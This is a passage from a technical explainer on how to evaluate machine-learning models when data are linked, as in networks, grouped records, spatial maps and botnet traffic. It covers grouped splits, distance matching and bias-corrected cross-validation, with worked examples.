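They then ran the same classifier on each sample and on the full network. The classifier estimates a node's class probabilities as the weighted average of its neighbours' probabilities, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on the links.

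Node sampling and plain edge sampling produced sparse networks, and their samples had to include at least half of the original nodes to give a reasonable estimate of the classifier's AUC on the full network. Samples from the other two methods had to include at least 30%. On the citation networks, samples of 10% to 30% gave too low an AUC under all four methods.

Node sampling does so badly because it separates nodes from their neighbours. In a sample of 10% of the nodes, each node keeps only 10% of its neighbours on average. A node with four neighbours has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of losing all of them, which leaves the classifier with no neighbours to predict from. The chance falls to 24% for a sample of 30% of the nodes and 6% for a sample of half.

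The same thing happens when a developer assigns a random fifth of the nodes to the test set and deletes every link between the two sides. Each test node keeps a fifth of its neighbours, so the score can greatly underestimate how well the model will do on the full network. Holding out a compact region preserves more links, but nodes at its edge still lose many neighbours, and the region may have an unusual mix of classes. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, forest fire sampling, which collects nodes near one another, distorted the class shares considerably, especially in the smallest samples. The distortion probably did little harm to their classifier, which learns no general rule from the sample, but they expected a larger effect on models that do.

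### Matching the rate of familiar objects

Researchers in relational learning first separated related examples, then moved to controlling how much they overlap. In *Autocorrelation and Linkage Cause Bias in Evaluation of Relational Learners*, Jensen and Neville (2002) showed that objects shared by training and test examples, such as a studio that made films in both sets, can inflate test accuracy. They proposed a sampling method that prevents the two sets from sharing objects.

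Körner and Wrobel (2006), in *Bias-free hypothesis evaluation in multirelational domains*, replied that such procedures address only one kind of bias that links cause. A test that excludes every studio seen in training underestimates performance if most future films will come from those studios.

A random split doesn't reproduce the right rate of familiar studios either. Suppose it holds out a fifth of the films. If a test film's studio made five films, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. If the studio made only two films, the chance is 80%. These rates depend on the share of films held out and the number of films each studio has in the file. They aren't necessarily related to how often the model will be used on films from a known studio.

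Körner and Wrobel proposed generalised subgraph sampling, which starts from the probability that a future case will involve an object already seen in training. A subgraph here is an example together with the objects linked to it, such as a film with its studio and actors. The method chooses the test set so that test cases involve familiar objects with the same probability. Complete separation of training and test objects is the special case in which that probability is zero. They illustrated the method with data from the Internet Movie Database. A shorter version of the paper for another conference, also called *Bias-free hypothesis evaluation in multirelational domains* (2006), describes the method as establishing the required amount of linked objects in the test set.

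Choosing a test set is a bin-packing problem, in which items of different sizes have to fit into containers of fixed capacity. Suppose a developer wants ten test hosts from new networks, and the networks contain 3, 4, 7, 12 and 24 hosts. Holding out the networks with 3 and 7 hosts gives exactly ten.

Packing is easier with the 20 networks of ten hosts. Suppose a quarter of future hosts will come from new networks. For a test set of 40 hosts, the developer holds out one whole network and takes the other 30 hosts from the remaining 19 networks, one or two from each. This leaves 160 hosts for training. The expected error is about 5.22 for the ten hosts in the new network and 1.12 for the other 30, so the expected score is

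$$\tfrac{1}{4}(5.22) + \tfrac{3}{4}(1.12) \approx 2.15.$$

The true error of the final model on this mixture is 2.13.

The match is good on average, but a single test set of this kind is very unreliable because it contains only one new network. If the network effects and the noise are normally distributed, the measured error on one held-out network has a standard deviation of about 6.1, which is larger than its mean. More than a third of the time, the chosen network will lie close enough to the overall mean that the expected error on its hosts is below 2. The score for the whole 40-host test has a mean of 2.15 and a standard deviation of about 1.5.

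Packing can also cause the distortion that Taboola found, but in the opposite direction. With a quota of ten hosts, the networks of 12 and 24 hosts are too large to hold out whole, so all the "new" networks in the test set are small. A larger test set would help, but it would leave less data for training.

### Scoring known and new groups separately

A developer can avoid the packing problem by measuring the two kinds of error separately and combining them afterwards. If π is the share of future cases that will come from new groups, the expected error is

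$$R = \pi R_{\text{new}} + (1-\pi)R_{\text{known}}.$$

For the 20 networks, the developer estimates the first error by leaving out one network at a time, and the second by leaving out one host at a time. With π = 0.25, the combined estimate is 0.25 × 5.22 + 0.75 × 1.11 ≈ 2.14. This is about as close to the true error as the estimate from the packed test set, but much more precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 instead of about 1.5, because every network is held out once. If the expected share of new networks changes, the developer only has to recalculate the weighted sum.

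Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the new networks, even though they make up only a quarter of the cases. The 200 hosts give a precise estimate of the error in known networks, but the estimate for new networks rests on only 20 networks.

"Known" also has to mean the same in the test as in use. The error of 1.11 is for a network with nine hosts in the training data. If the training data includes only one host from a network and the model predicts that host's value for the rest, the error is 2. When many future hosts will come from networks with few training hosts, the developer needs a third category for them, or should remove hosts from the training data until the test networks have a realistic number of training hosts.

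The formula works for any average of losses, such as the error rate or squared error, but not for the AUC, which compares pairs of one positive and one negative case. If a quarter of each class comes from new networks, 37.5% of the pairs contain one host from a known network and one from a new network. Separate AUCs for known and new networks leave these pairs out, so the developer has to pool the predictions with suitable weights and calculate a single AUC.

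### Class shares

A grouped split can produce a test set with very few or no cases of one class. In *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance*, Catania, Guerra and colleagues (2022) used 19 recordings of network traffic, 14 of botnets and five of normal use. If a developer holds out four recordings at random, there is about a 26% chance that all four are of botnets, which would leave no way to measure false alarms.

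A stratified grouped split keeps groups whole while making the class shares on each side as similar as possible. A simple method sorts the groups from largest to smallest, then places each one in the fold where it brings the folds' class shares and sizes closest to their targets. In the botnet data, this would put one normal recording in each of five folds. As with GraphPart and DataSAIL, which can also balance labels, a good split may not exist. If one recording contained most of the normal traffic, whichever fold received it would have most of that traffic too.

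Balancing the classes across folds makes the score more stable, but the test set may still be unrepresentative in other ways. Two folds can have the same share of malicious hosts even though one contains a few large networks and the other many small ones. Balanced folds can also hide how much a detector's performance differs between customers when some customers have no infected hosts and others have many.

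The dataset's class shares may be wrong for the intended use. In the botnet data, 92% of the 20,866 connections belonged to botnets, far more than on an ordinary network. When Catania and colleagues split the data by recording, the median model detected about 93% of botnet connections and correctly passed about 78% of normal ones. With the dataset's class shares, a model with those rates would misclassify about 8% of connections. On a network where 1% of connections belong to botnets, it would misclassify about 22%, because nearly all connections would be normal and it would raise a false alarm on about 22% of those.

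Reweighting the two error rates gives the second figure without changing the split. This assumes that each class's error rate stays the same when the class shares change. That may not hold if, for instance, the normal traffic in the recordings is simpler than normal traffic on a real network.

### The debate over maps

Researchers who make maps have had a similar argument about distance instead of group membership. Wadoux and colleagues (2021) objected that blocked splits, which Roberts and colleagues recommended, underestimate a map's accuracy. The objection applies when the map covers the same region as the measurements, so most of its points are near a measurement. Rabinowicz and Rosset's climate map, with measurements at random points, is the clearest case.

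Measurements often come in clusters, however, around roads, towns or research stations, and then a random split can be far too optimistic while a blocked one is too pessimistic. Suppose an outcome has a variance of 1, and the correlation between two places falls by half with every 10 kilometres. A crude model predicts the value at each place by copying the nearest measurement. At a distance of h kilometres, its expected squared error is

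$$2\big(1 - 0.5^{h/10}\big).$$

Suppose each measurement is a kilometre from another in the same town, but a typical place on the map is 10 kilometres from the nearest measurement. Blocks leave 50 kilometres between a held-out measurement and the training data.

| Test | Distance to nearest training point | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 1 km | 0.13 |
| Typical place on the map | 10 km | 1.00 |
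| Blocked split | 50 km | 1.94 |

The random split understates the error by a factor of more than seven, and the blocked split nearly doubles it.

Nearest-neighbour distance matching aims for the middle row. The developer first measures how far the places on the map are from their nearest measurements. For each held-out measurement, the developer then removes close neighbours from the training data until the held-out cases have about the same distribution of distances. If the measurements are spread at random over the map, the distances already match, and the method is ordinary cross-validation. If the map is of another continent, the method removes everything nearby and has much the same effect as blocking. Lavertu and colleagues recommended the same principle for peptides, using similarity instead of distance on the ground.

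The match covers only the distance to the nearest measurement. A place with one measurement 10 kilometres away is harder to predict than a place with six at that distance. If the measurements are all from lowlands, the score doesn't show how the model will do on mountains, even when the distances match. Removing neighbours also leaves less training data, which can make the score a little pessimistic.

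When the map covers a region that people can visit, taking new measurements at randomly chosen places avoids these difficulties. Because those places are a random sample of the region, the map's average error at them is an unbiased estimate of its average error across the whole region, however strongly the places are correlated. This sampling costs money and is impossible for a map of the future.

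### Correcting the score instead of the split

The corrected score CV_c from Rabinowicz and Rosset lets the developer keep random folds, with their natural class shares and group sizes, by adding an estimate of the bias w_cv to the cross-validation score. Yuval and Rosset point out that methods that leave out clusters suit only certain kinds of dependence. In those methods, the structure of the data also dictates the number of folds, whereas the correction has neither restriction.

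The calculation is simplest for models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes, such as ordinary regression. Write h_ij for the weight that the prediction for example i gives to the outcome of example j. If future cases will come from new groups and the loss is squared error, the correction is

$$w_{cv} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} h_{ij}\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i, y_j),$$

averaged over the inputs. Each term is large when the model relies heavily on an example that is strongly related to the one it is predicting.

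For the model that always predicts the overall mean in the 20 networks, every weight is 1/199, and the formula gives the 0.36 gap between the cross-validated error and the true error.

The developer has to use the data to estimate the covariance between hosts in the same network, which is 4 here. With only 20 networks and normally distributed effects, the estimate will typically be off by about a third, and the correction will be off by the same proportion. This error matters little when the correction is 0.36, but much more when a flexible model needs a correction of several points.

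For other models, Yuval and Rosset estimate the correction by simulation. For new observations of known entities on a later day, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fit a statistical model that estimates how much outcomes vary between entities, between days and at random.
2. Draw an artificial effect for every entity and hold these effects fixed.
3. Draw artificial day effects and a new set of outcomes, then retrain the predictive model and predict each held-out example. Repeat this many times.
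4. For each example, calculate the covariance over these repetitions between its outcome and L₂ of its prediction (for squared error, twice the prediction).
5. Return to step 2 with new entity effects, and average the results.

The entity effects stay fixed within each round because the model will still benefit from them in use. Any remaining covariance comes from the shared days, and the model won't have that help when it predicts for a future day.

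The same reasoning applies to the networks whose effects are half permanent and half temporary, each part with a variance of 2. Only the temporary part of the covariance will disappear by next year, so the correction for squared error is 2 × 2 = 4. This raises the random-split score from 1.11 to 5.11, close to the true error of 5.1.

This example also shows how much the method depends on its model. The developer can't tell from a single year's data how much of a network's effect is permanent, because the permanent and temporary parts always occur together. The correct addition would be 0 if all of the effect were permanent and 8 if none of it were. To determine the correction, the developer needs measurements from at least two years or some outside knowledge. Similarly, if infected hosts share a vendor but the statistical model includes only networks, the simulation will leave out the help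 that comes from the vendor.

For spatial data, Yuval and Rosset consider using measurements from several regions, for example of house prices, to predict values in another region. They take the estimated covariance between two places in the same region and subtract the average covariance between places in different regions. This leaves only the covariance that a place in a new region would not share with the measured places. If the covariance is 0.9 within a region and averages 0.1 between regions, the simulated outcomes have a covariance of 0.8 within regions and none between them. The method is exact for linear mixed models (regressions with random effects for groups or places) under squared error, and approximate for other models.

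The simulation can require a lot of computation. With 100 rounds of entity effects and 100 draws of day effects in each, the developer has to retrain the model once per fold on each of 10,000 artificial datasets. Yuval and Rosset therefore give faster approximations for some types of model. Their theory also assumes that the same training data always produce the same predictions, which is untrue of most neural networks because they usually start from random weights.

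In simulations and studies of real data, Rabinowicz and Rosset found that the correction substantially improved both the estimate of error and the choice of model. Yuval and Rosset extended the method to deep neural networks, and also found that the corrected score was better than ordinary cross-validation on artificial and real data, including data with clustered and spatial dependence. They note that the simulation converges on the right correction if the estimated parameters are the true ones. Developers can seldom check this with real data, so it is worth comparing the corrected score with the score from a grouped split where one is possible. For new networks, the two scores should roughly agree, and a large gap suggests that the statistical model does not capture some of the dependence.

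### When nobody knows the future overlap

All these methods require some idea of how future cases will relate to the training data. Taboola's article ends with this problem. The company recommends both new items and items it has shown before, so its test set should contain both, but the right proportion is, in the article's words, "hard to say".

Developers can often use past records to estimate roughly how many cases will involve new items or networks. The developer picks an earlier date, lists every item or network seen before it, and counts how many later cases involve ones not on the list. This requires dates and identifiers but no labels. The count should cover as much time as the model will run between updates. If the company retrains its model every night, most of the next day's items may already be in the training data, but many more new ones will appear if the model runs for a year.

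If there is no such history, the developer can report scores for several plausible kinds of overlap. Catania and colleagues did this with their botnet data, training models on 2,000 connections and testing them on 1,000. They used four kinds of split and repeated each 25 times. The first was random, the second kept each recording on one side, and the third kept each cluster of similar connections on one side, as a substitute for recorded groups. The fourth filled the test set with the connections least like an initial sample, so that it contained rare cases.

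They also measured how unfamiliar the test connections were. They shuffled the values of each input in the training set to make artificial connections, and trained a classifier to tell real training connections from artificial ones. They then counted how many test connections the classifier labelled as artificial. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

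| Split | Test cases not recognised | Median balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 0.91 |
| By recording | 6% | 0.85 |
| By cluster | 17% | 0.82 |
| Most dissimilar cases | 6% | 0.75 |

The share of unfamiliar cases does not reliably predict how much accuracy falls. The split by cluster had nearly three times as many unfamiliar cases as the split by dissimilarity, but accuracy on it was higher. The loss depends on which cases are unfamiliar, because a few unusual connections near the boundary between the classes can lower accuracy more than many in a region where all the traffic is malicious.

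The figure of 0.75 is better read as the result of one difficult test than as the worst performance the model would show, which Catania and colleagues suggest it could be. It is a median, so about half of the repetitions gave a lower figure, and a new botnet could differ from the 14 in the data more than they differ from each other. The range from 0.75 to 0.91 is also not a confidence interval, because each figure estimates performance on a different kind of future traffic.

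A developer choosing between models may not need to know the exact overlap. When every host in a network has the same infection status, a model that copies the label of the most similar training host makes errors only in new networks, and its error rate is 0.5π. A model that uses a general sign of infection has an error rate of 20% everywhere, so the two are equally good when π is 40%. If the developer believes that between 10% and 30% of future hosts will come from new networks, the copying model is better throughout that range. If the range is 20% to 60%, the copying model's error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and a developer who wants to limit the worst case would choose the model that uses the general sign.
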